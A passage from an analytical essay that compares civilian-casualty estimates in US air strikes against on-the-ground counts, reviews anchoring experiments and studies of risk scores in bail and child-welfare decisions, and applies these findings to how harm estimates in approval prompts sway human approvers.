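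The survey's timing and location make the gap harder to explain. The survey stops before a rule change in December 2016 allowed more ground commanders to call in strikes, and it leaves out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war. The coalition's figure includes both. Gopal also thinks the coalition had better informants in this part of Iraq than elsewhere. But a bias in the survey probably explains some of the gap. Journalists looking for ruined buildings will miss strikes that left little trace, such as a missile that hit fighters on a road, and many of those strikes may have harmed no civilians.

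Comparing the same strikes avoids these differences. Air Force analysts checked the survey's coordinates against the coalition's log and found that 30 of the 103 sites lay within 50 metres of a recorded strike. Khan and Gopal had found that six of those 30 strikes killed at least 21 civilians. Airwars reports that the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. With only 30 strikes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that killed civilians runs from about 8 to 39 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because strikes in one neighbourhood tend to resemble each other, but even 8 percent is about twelve times the coalition's figure.

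Two doubts remain about this comparison. The Iraqi air force bombed the same towns, so a coalition strike 50 metres from the damage may not have caused it. Survivors may also have had reasons to describe a dead fighter as a civilian, although Khan and Gopal looked for weapons and ISIS literature in the wreckage and mapped the houses where members had lived. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, argued that outside critics rely on scant information from questionable sources. His objection is fair for counts based on news reports and social media, but much weaker for a survey based on visits to every site.

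The log was also less complete than the military believed. An officer told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had the coordinates of every strike it had made. Analysts then said the coalition was unlikely to have hit Qaiyara's water plant, since the nearest recorded strike was 600 metres away. But the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. The military is likely to reject a report of deaths if the log shows no strike at the site.

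Poor detection is therefore probably the main reason for the gap. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an independent assessment that Congress required and the research organisation RAND carried out, concluded that air campaigns have an inherent problem detecting civilian harm, above all when the target is a building. It cites an official review which found that the military learned of 58 percent of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017 through outside reports. It also found that officials required stronger evidence to call a report credible than the stated standard of "more likely than not". Lewis co-wrote this assessment too, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the 2010 and 2018 criticisms.

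### What site visits added to the military's files

The largest public collection of outcome records comes from lawsuits and freedom of information requests. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, from September 2014 to January 2018. The military judged 216 of the reports credible. Its investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

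The Times visited 60 of the sites in the credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 credible cases, reporters found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. Their findings about why civilians had died differed from those in the files. The shares in the table do not add up to 100 percent because several causes can apply to one strike.

| | Credible cases in the military's files | Sites visited |
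|---|---|---|
| Someone mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Nobody detected the civilians | A fifth of cases, slightly less of the casualties | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
| The strike set off other explosives | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Civilians entered the area after the weapon was on its way | Over half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure given |

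The differences make sense because the files rest mainly on video. A man who walks into the frame just before impact is easy to see, and this is the most common cause in the files, but a family under a roof is not visible before or after the strike. If analysts mistake a civilian for a fighter, the video of the strike will seem to show a dead fighter. Lewis and a colleague made this argument in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Staff study and predicted that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications.

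The percentages for the visited sites are rough. They correspond to 6 and 13 of the 35 cases, and 6 out of 35 would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 34 percent even if the sites were a random sample. The sites were not random, because reporters could only use places they could reach and where survivors remained. The shares of casualties are even less reliable, since one strike that killed a hundred people can outweigh dozens that killed one or two each. The visits do show that failure to see civilians was a common and very deadly cause of civilian casualties, and McNeal's breakdown has no category for it.

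Khan found many reasons why nobody saw the civilians. Analysts sometimes declared an area free of civilians after a scan as short as 11 seconds. Before a strike on a Mosul hospital in February 2017, they saw children in still images of the building and decided that attacking at night would address the risk to them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six. Moving a strike from day to night lowers the estimate, but it protects people only if they leave in the evening.

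More time to observe a target did not always help. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family, after a source had apparently confused the house with a nearby compound that ISIS had once used. A drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. According to the investigation that Khan and Gopal obtained, the footage showed nothing openly suspicious, but analysts considered men opening a gate typical of an ISIS headquarters. They also noted that no women or children had appeared outdoors. But women in Mosul rarely went out under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. The military judged the report of civilian deaths credible within six weeks but left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman called an administrative oversight.

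### The strike on Tokhar

In July 2016, US-backed forces were fighting ISIS near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. A US special operations task force saw what it believed was a large group of fighters about two kilometres from the fighting. It watched them travel in pickup trucks to three "staging areas" where it believed there were no civilians, and concluded that they were gathering for a counterattack. Shortly before 3 a.m. on July 19, it bombed the three areas and five vehicles. It reported killing 85 ISIS fighters.

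Accounts of a very large number of civilian deaths appeared online almost immediately, and the task force opened a full investigation. Investigators concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. They found no negligence or wrongdoing, judged existing procedures good enough to continue operations, and recommended no further action. The military authorised no payments to the survivors.

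Khan's team reached Tokhar in December 2018. Villagers told them the staging areas were houses. Every night for a month, about 200 people had walked to the edge of the hamlet and slept in four homes there, because these were the farthest from the fighting. Drones had flown overhead for weeks, which reassured the villagers because they assumed the coalition knew who they were. They said ISIS had not been near any of the four houses. The team collected the names of the dead house by house, checked them against other sources and counted more than 120. Survivors had spent almost two weeks digging out the bodies and never found some of them.

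If the villagers are right, the task force mistook civilians for fighters and failed to notice that families were sleeping in the houses. Better tables of how many people live in a Syrian farmhouse would not have prevented either mistake, since about 200 people were sharing four homes, much like the relatives who crowded into the Malaka house in Gaza. Khan found that neighbours gathered in one house or a small group of houses when they heard aircraft, although the military assumed in some of its files that people would leave their homes. An honest review of past strikes could have corrected that assumption for many later estimates.

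The apparent size of the forecasting error at Tokhar also depends heavily on who counts the dead. The task force expected no civilians to be there, so its forecast was too low by 7 to 24 people by the military's count and by more than 120 by the Times's.

### Forecasts next to tolls

For a few strikes, the forecast can be compared with the recorded death toll. In June 2015 the coalition bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in an area ringed by occupied apartment houses. Planners had adjusted their choice of weapons until their model estimated zero civilian deaths. The explosives in the factory blew up, sending out a visible shock wave that reached more than 750 feet, and a military investigation found that as many as 70 people had died. Many were from displaced families who had moved into abandoned buildings nearby. The official method leaves out such secondary explosions, but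 in at least half of the strikes with secondary explosions that the Times visited, the target was something like a bomb factory or a power station, where the military could have foreseen the danger.

In January 2017, the military expected no civilian casualties from a pre-planned strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul. The strike killed 16 civilians in three homes and left a nearby house of ISIS fighters untouched. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and judged the report of civilian deaths not credible. Until it acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, anyone comparing its forecast with its own record of the outcome would have found zero deaths in both and counted the forecast as accurate.

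Some of the deadliest strikes have no forecast to compare with the recorded deaths. On March 17, 2017, a coalition bomb aimed at two snipers in western Mosul set off explosives that ISIS had placed in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that planners had not made even an informal estimate. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres, bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were there. The investigating general concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if he had known how many people were inside.

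These cases show which inputs were missing, but a handful of disasters can't show whether the method is calibrated. The full set of military files can't either, although many contain the original casualty estimate, because the military opens a file only after someone reports harm. Suppose planners forecast 1 casualty for each of 100 strikes, and 90 of the strikes harm nobody while the other ten harm 10 people each. The forecasts are correct on average. If only the ten harmful strikes lead to files, an analyst who reads the files will see a forecast of 1 and a toll of 10 in each, and will conclude that the method underestimates harm tenfold.

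Undercounting has the opposite effect, making estimates look too high when they are compared with the record. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground, the military's tolls for credible cases roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases, Khan found that the real toll was nearly double the official one. Suppose 100 strikes are each estimated to cause 4 casualties and cause 400 in all, but the military records only 200. An analyst who recalibrates the method against the record will cut its estimates in half. A later strike that will cause 12 casualties then gets an estimate of 6, which is below a cut-off of 10, and goes ahead.

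Lewis and Goodman call this a vicious cycle. But if investigators kept finding half of the casualties, the estimates would drop to half the true figure and stay there, because they would then match the record and look well calibrated. They would fall further only if detection got worse, for instance because investigators examined strikes with low estimates less carefully.

It is also unclear how far this has already happened. If nobody has recalibrated the US method, missing deaths cannot have entered its formulas that way, and its blast tables rest only partly on combat observations. For now, the undercount is more likely to affect commanders' judgment. A commander whose last fifty strikes were recorded as harming nobody has little reason to question another estimate of zero. Lewis and Goodman suggested in Just Security that machine learning could improve the estimates, but a model trained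 on the military's recorded deaths would reproduce the undercount even if nobody decided to recalibrate.

A sound test would be to pick strikes at random and count the casualties on the ground. Khan and Gopal did most of this in their three areas, since they looked for every strike and not only the ones with allegations. But they didn't have the military's forecasts to compare with their counts. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding out what had happened would take both the military's view from the air and interviews with people on the ground.

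## Laboratory experiments on how a number moves a judgement

A commander who reads an estimate of zero casualties before a strike has no outcome yet to compare it with. How far the estimate changes the commander's own view of the danger is a separate question from whether it is right. For half a century, psychologists have studied how far numbers change people's judgements, mostly by showing them numbers that contain no information.

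### The wheel and the dice

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

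One way to measure the pull is to ask how much of the gap between the two anchors reappears in the answers:

$$\frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

A 0 would mean that people ignored the wheel, and a 1 that they copied it.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, again about 36 percent of the gap between the two demands.

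In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three psychologists tested numbers that were presented as random. As Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased?*, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of 3 or 9 months on probation, which the instructions said was randomly generated. In another experiment, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice that the experimenters had loaded to give a 3 or a 9. Afterwards, 79 percent of these lawyers called the demand irrelevant to their decision. In both experiments, participants who got the higher number gave longer sentences.

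| Source of the number | Participants | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question about one or three years | 42 | 0.83 |
| A demand described as random | 39 | 0.71 |
| Dice thrown by the participant | 52 | 0.80 |

The samples and effect sizes come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021). The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If sentence lengths follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means about 79 percent of people given the high number chose a longer sentence than the average person given the low one.

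These experiments are small, though. The 95 percent confidence interval for the dice result runs from a *d* of about 0.2 to about 1.4, and the interval for the demand described as random starts just above zero. Participants also had to say whether the demand was too low, too high or just right before they gave a sentence, which made them think about it, whereas an engineer can approve an action without comparing the score with anything.

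### What has held up

Anchoring has replicated well, unlike many other findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. More unusual forms of anchoring have replicated less well. For example, two large preregistered attempts found no sign that people anchor on numbers flashed too briefly to notice, according to *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications.

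The largest synthesis, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes. The average difference between high and low anchors is 0.83 on a scale close to *d*, and it stays large after a correction for unpublished null results. Individual results vary greatly, though, and the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people see it only incidentally. The wheel and dice experiments that made anchoring famous are therefore among its less dependable demonstrations. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than early studies had reported. That effect was also larger when the anchor wasn't random.

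Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The effect size was 0.58 for seeing an anchor rather than none, and 0.91 for seeing a high anchor rather than a low one. Correcting for signs of publication bias reduced these to 0.40 and 0.62, which are still substantial. Legal professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of study, but the difference could be due to chance.

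*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied many conditions at once, including several that are relevant to an engineer who reads approval requests all day. Anchors had a stronger effect when people had something else on their minds and a weaker one when they felt they knew the subject. Incentives made little or no difference, as in the wheel experiment, although Schley and Weingarten's synthesis suggests that they help. Measures designed to counter the bias reduced it, but a simple warning is probably not enough. FORRT's page on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed and one mixed attempt to replicate a finding that warnings make people adjust further from a starting number.

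### When moving towards the number is right

A harm estimate is calculated from evidence, unlike a number from a spun wheel, so an approver who didn't adjust their judgement in response would be ignoring that evidence. The mistake is adjusting it by too much or too little.

Suppose the engineer with the deletion request guesses that 200 of the 4,000 accounts are live, and knows from experience that such guesses are typically off by 100. A tool estimates 50. If the two errors are unrelated and neither source is biased, the best combined figure moves from the engineer's guess towards the tool's by the fraction

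$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a typical error. A tool that is typically off by 50 deserves a weight of 0.8, and one that is off by 200 deserves 0.2. Dice deserve nothing. Compare an engineer who moves 36 percent of the way whatever the source:

| The number 50 came from | Best combined estimate | Always moving 36 percent |
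|---|---|---|
| A tool typically off by 50 | 80 | 146 |
| A tool typically off by 200 | 170 | 146 |
| Dice | 200 | 146 |

This engineer trusts the good tool too little and the other two sources too much. Their shift from 200 to 146 on a single request doesn't reveal either mistake, so an experiment that only shows people moving towards a harm estimate can't establish that the estimate has biased them.

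An experiment could test whether approvers use harm estimates as information by varying how accurate the estimates are. Approvers would see the same requests with accurate estimates, inaccurate estimates and no estimates, and would have a fair chance to learn which estimates were accurate. If they were using the estimates as information, they would rely on them less as accuracy fell. If they instead followed accurate and inaccurate estimates equally, a wrong estimate would mislead them, and requiring human approval would add little protection.

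The legal studies approximate this test, though they weren't designed to, because their anchors range from numbers a court should consider to numbers it should ignore. Compared with no anchor, irrelevant numbers had an effect of 0.52, numbers from one of the parties 0.57 and relevant ones 0.59. These differences are tiny and not statistically reliable. The "irrelevant" group includes some numbers that aren't purely random, such as awards in unrelated cases. In the studies that compared high anchors with low ones, the parties' numbers had a larger effect than irrelevant ones, 1.08 against 0.72, but this difference could also be due to chance.

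The metastudy is better evidence on this point because it varied how informative the anchor was instead of comparing different teams' experiments. Less informative anchors moved judgements less, so people do give less weight to a bad number. But the junior lawyers who called their dice irrelevant still didn't ignore them completely, as they should have.

Results with actual risk predictions are less encouraging. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked laypeople to predict outcomes for criminal defendants and loan applicants with help from an algorithm. The algorithm made their predictions more accurate on average. But people could not judge well how accurate the algorithm was, or how accurate they were themselves, and they did not rely on it more when its predictions were better. This is hard to do, because a prediction of 30 percent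 looks the same whether or not it suits the case, and someone with no extra information about a defendant has little else to go on. An engineer who can query the database is better placed to judge an estimate if they actually run the query.

### From a judgement of risk to a decision

In most anchoring experiments, participants estimate a number. An approver has to say yes or no, and it isn't obvious that an anchor's effect on estimates carries over to such decisions.

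Psychologists disagree about what an anchor changes. Some think that comparing a case with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, so people come to see the case differently. Others think that the anchor changes how people use the rating scale but not how they see the case, which is called scale distortion. Suppose an engineer would have rated the deletion a 5, but rates it a 3 after seeing the tool's 2. If the first explanation is right, the engineer now thinks the deletion is safer. If scale distortion is right, the engineer thinks it is as dangerous as before and would refuse it just as readily.

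The legal evidence is mixed on whether a number changes what people believe. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments in which a larger claim for damages raised the award without changing how badly hurt the plaintiff seemed. Englich cites some of the same work for the finding that the claim also shifted people's judgement of whether the defendant had caused the injury, which looks like a change of belief. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either account, and that each may explain some cases.

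In the randomised trial *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2016) measured surgeons' risk estimates separately from their decisions. They sent 779 surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. About half the surgeons also saw a calculator's figure for the risk of serious complications or death from operating. For a patient whose intestine was losing its blood supply, the calculator's figure was 25 percent. Surgeons who didn't see it put the risk at 64.6 percent on average, and those who did put it at 43.7 percent. For appendicitis, the calculator's figure was 5 percent, and the average estimates were 24.4 percent without it and 13.4 percent with it. In both cases, the average among surgeons who saw the figure was a little more than halfway from the other group's average to the calculator's figure.

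Despite their different risk estimates, both groups reported the same average likelihood of recommending an operation, 3.7 on a five-point scale across the four cases. This may be reasonable, since the risk of operating matters only in comparison with the risk of waiting. The average could also hide shifts that cancelled out. Still, the trial suggests that a number can change someone's estimate without changing their decision. No group saw a wrong figure, so the trial can't show whether surgeons would also have moved their estimates halfway towards those of an inaccurate calculator.

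In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 laypeople make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. Showing people a risk score changed how they turned a given level of perceived risk into a decision. In the loan cases, people with the score became more averse to risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial cases, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 percent.

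This effect differs from anchoring because a person can believe exactly what an accurate score implies and still decide differently when the screen shows the risk and leaves them to remember everything else. Loans and deletion requests have purposes as well as risks, so a prompt that shows only "expected harm" may make engineers more cautious than they would otherwise choose to be, even if every estimate is right. The finding comes from one experiment with volunteers who weren't responsible for real defendants or budgets, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The surgeons showed no such shift on average, possibly because they were experts deciding on cases from their own field.

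### Strikes with an unknown bystander

The law also gives commanders no figure for how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify. In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) asked experts to judge hypothetical strikes and found little agreement about what was proportionate. When trained people disagree this much, it is hard to tell whether an estimate has pulled any one of them away from the right answer. Without an agreed standard, people may also be more likely to rely on a number they are given, such as an official limit.

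The inputs to an estimate can also be uncertain. A collateral damage estimate counts civilians, so someone has to decide whether an unidentified person is one. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, in *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024), ran five experiments on this with 2,204 people. In the first, 464 Americans read about a pilot who could kill an Islamic State chemical weapons maker only by also killing a second person in the same building. 24.2 percent said the pilot should fire when the second person was an innocent civilian, compared with 58.5 percent when nobody knew who the person was.

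The natural explanation is that people assume a stranger in a war zone is an enemy, and a follow-up with 93 participants gives this some support. Of these, 61 percent thought the stranger belonged to Islamic State. Those who would fire put the chance of this at 71 percent on average, compared with 46 percent among those who would not. Danielson and colleagues acknowledge that this gap doesn't show whether people decide to fire because they think the stranger is an enemy, or decide first and then find it easier to think so.

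People's assumption that the stranger was a combatant looks weaker than their willingness to bomb. Across the follow-up and a later experiment, they put the chance that the stranger was a combatant at only 56 to 58 percent on average. About half of the 203 people in the later experiment said the stranger was a combatant, whether the war was real or between two invented countries. A guess slightly above half may not be a mistake, since a weapons maker had just run into the building where this person was. The ratings in the first experiment seem harder to defend, because people judged the stranger more deserving of death than a farmer who made money from the Islamic State takeover.

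In one of the five experiments, Danielson and colleagues told 297 people the chance that the bystander was an enemy, instead of leaving it unknown. Each person saw one figure, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Each extra percentage point raised the odds of approving the strike by about 2 percent, so a rise from 40 to 60 percent would raise them by about half. The figure affected people's decisions, but it explained only about 7 percent of the variation in their answers, and 30 percent approved the strike even when told the bystander was certainly a civilian.

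When the stated chance was 50 percent, 40 percent of people approved, compared with 58.5 percent of those given no information in the first experiment. These results can't establish that an explicit "we can't tell" restrains people more than silence does, because the group that saw 50 percent was small and its target was a different man. A direct comparison would be useful and cheap to run.

Higher approval for the unidentified bystander appeared again in 2020, but all the evidence comes from one research team. The participants were members of the public in the United States and Britain, not officers, and the British were less willing to bomb. Danielson and colleagues attribute that difference to attitudes towards total war, the view that a whole enemy nation is a legitimate target.

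### Units, ranges and limits

People can judge the same fact differently depending on the format used to express it. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries on hypothetical cases. Judges who set sentences in months gave shorter ones than judges who set them in years. Whoever designs an authorization form makes the same kind of choice when deciding how to express a strike's harm in casualties or an agent's harm in dollars or records.

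Tversky and Kahneman found that the format of a question can greatly change a forecast. They asked one group for values that a quantity, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, had only a 10 percent chance of falling below or above. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds against the quantity falling beyond them. If the groups had agreed, the median odds would have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1. Neither format produced well-calibrated forecasts. Events the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, and events the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time. An analyst asked for "a casualty figure we have a 10 percent chance of exceeding" may therefore imply a different risk from one asked "how likely are more than 10 casualties?"

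Ranges that people produce by judgement tend to be too narrow, which matters because adding a range is the obvious way to improve a bare estimate of 5. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time, but it fell outside them about 30 percent of the time. They attribute part of this to anchoring, because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. A commander who sees "3 to 8" might therefore be more confident than one who sees "5", without having better reason to be. A range calculated from past errors would avoid the problem, but only if someone had recorded those errors.

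The metastudy found that the precision of an anchor made little or no difference to how much it influenced people's judgements. This suggests that spurious decimals, as in a score of 2.37 rather than 2, are a smaller danger than a wrong number, though the evidence comes from a single study of general judgements.

Presenting a competing number doesn't reliably reduce the anchoring effect either. When Bystranowski and colleagues compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.63 without a competing number and 0.40 with one. When they compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a competing number (1.18) than without one (0.84), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

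The event a number refers to may matter more than the number's format. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, returning the marble each time. The chance of winning was 52 percent, but most people preferred a bet with a 50 percent chance, apparently because the 10 percent had anchored them. An agent's plan with seven steps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of harm, also has a 52 percent chance of causing harm at least once. An engineer who sees only the figure for each step is likely to underestimate the danger of the whole plan, so the prompt should give the chance of harm for the whole plan.

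The limit on a scale can also act as an anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues told some judges that the law capped the damages they could award, and those judges awarded more than judges who were not told about a cap. The effect was 0.46 among 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 among 58 American judges, and other teams have found the same with mock jurors. A cap is meant to hold awards down, and it does for the largest claims, but for smaller claims it gives judges a high number to start from. These experiments did not involve approving strikes or database commands. If the effect carries over, though, a casualty cut-off of 10 could make an estimate of 8 seem moderate to an officer who would have hesitated over it without the cut-off.

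## What happened when courts and child protection agencies used risk scores

Unlike a volunteer who reads about an invented defendant, a bail judge has habits to fall back on and people to answer to. Courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores on real cases long enough for researchers to study whether the scores changed decisions and whether the new decisions were better.

### From criminal record to recommendation

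The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) forecasts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a new violent crime, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. It uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

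The scores can be calculated by hand. To estimate the risk of a new violent arrest, the tool adds 2 points if the current charge is violent, and 1 more if the defendant is also 20 or younger. It adds 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for having any earlier conviction, and 1 more for earlier violent convictions, or 2 if there are at least three. A total of 4 or more produces a "violence flag". A 19-year-old with no convictions gets the flag if they face a violent charge while another charge is pending. A 45-year-old arrested for theft, with three violent convictions and nothing pending, has 3 points and no flag. The tool also adds up points for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of any new arrest, and converts each total to a score from 1 to 6.

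The PSA provides scores, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research leaves local officials to draw up the table that matches those scores to recommended release conditions. Two counties can therefore give a defendant the same scores but different recommendations. A judge who rejects a recommendation may disagree with the forecast or only with where officials set the cut-off.

The developers began with 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The weights are therefore based on people whom judges had chosen to release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises each court to validate the tool on local cases before using it, or after a year if that isn't possible, and to repeat the check every few years.

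A score from 1 to 6, like the engineer's "2 out of 10", is not a probability, and only local outcome data can link it to one. The recommendations do separate safer defendants from riskier ones. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on Utah defendants whom judges released without cash bail and without seeing the PSA. Within two years, 9.8 percent of those whom the tool and its local table would have recommended for release had a new arrest or citation, compared with 17.4 percent of those whom the table would have advised against releasing without conditions. More than four in five people in the second group had no recorded new offence.

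### The Allegheny tool

When someone phones the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown the screener a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked. One statistical model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the same child. Both used hundreds of items from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. The software sorted the probabilities into 20 equal-sized groups and showed the screener the highest group number that either model gave any child on the call.

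So a score of 20 could mean that a child was among the 5 percent most likely to enter foster care, or only among the 5 percent most likely to be the subject of another call. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that later versions predict only removal from the home, because a high score for further calls could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

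The tool also required screeners to get a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the child's score for placement was 18 or more.

Equal-sized groups do not mean equal steps in risk. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where the screen also gave the predicted chance of removal within two years:

| Score | Predicted chance of removal |
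|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 48% |

Risk rises far more between scores of 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15. Staff knew the scale was uneven, but in their meetings they appear to have discussed only the score, not the percentage.

The usual measure of accuracy for such tools is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is the chance that the tool gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed than to one whom it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the Colorado model and 0.72 for Allegheny's. These figures are not evidence of calibration, because an AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. It would be the same if every percentage in the Colorado table were twice what it should be.

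The agency that uses the score also decides whether to remove a child, so a model could predict removals well by reproducing the agency's past habits. Grimon and Mills checked the scores against hospital records, which the developers had not had. Among children whose scores were hidden from staff, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This supports the way the scores rank children, but it does not support the 48 percent figure.

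### How much the scores changed judges' decisions

Kentucky judges had risk scores before the PSA existed, and in 2011 the state required them to use one. The Intercept (2020) describes law professor Megan Stevenson's study of the change. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger effect for those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Other changes in those years could also have affected release rates, but a general shift in crime or jail policy would have to reverse itself to explain both the rise and the fall.

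Virginia gave judges a risk score when they sentenced people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score but also systematically departed from its recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In an earlier version, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high risk. This leniency reduces the forecasts' influence, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't measure blame.

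The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in the two states followed the tools. It also found little or no effect on incarceration in either state, although the tools recommended less of it for a large share of defendants. This can be consistent with Kentucky's initial rise in release without bail, since some of those released might otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

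A randomised trial can separate the effect of a risk score from the effects of other changes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge would see the PSA. Imai and colleagues found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that the score had little overall effect on decisions. Their analysis covers only one judge, which is a serious limit when judges differ as much as they do in Kentucky and Virginia. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that the trial also had no group in which the PSA alone decided, so comparing the judge with the tool requires further assumptions.

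The Utah trial is larger, with 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges there made the initial decision from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file held the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA and its recommendation. The counts that Imai and colleagues publish give these percentages:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
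|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, when the recommendation was release | 20% | 28% |
| Released without cash bail, when it was not | 15% | 16% |
| New arrest or citation within two years, all defendants | 16% | 17% |

The PSA made judges more willing to release the people it recommended for release, raising the share released without cash bail from 20 to 28 percent. That increase is much too large to be chance, but judges who saw the recommendation still required cash bail or detention for the other 72 percent. The PSA hardly changed decisions about other defendants. The small difference in new arrests could easily be chance.

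These judges mostly kept to their own, harsher practice rather than following the risk score, even though the file contained little else. The surgeons who saw a risk calculator were likewise no more or less likely, on average, to recommend an operation than those who did not.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

Judges who ignore a good forecast might also ignore a bad one, but the court studies couldn't test this because the scores in them were correct. Researchers could not ethically give child abuse screeners false scores as an experiment, but a technical fault in Allegheny County caused screeners there to receive false scores.

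Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long record could be scored as if it had none, and the screener would see a score that was too low. In other cases the score was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right.

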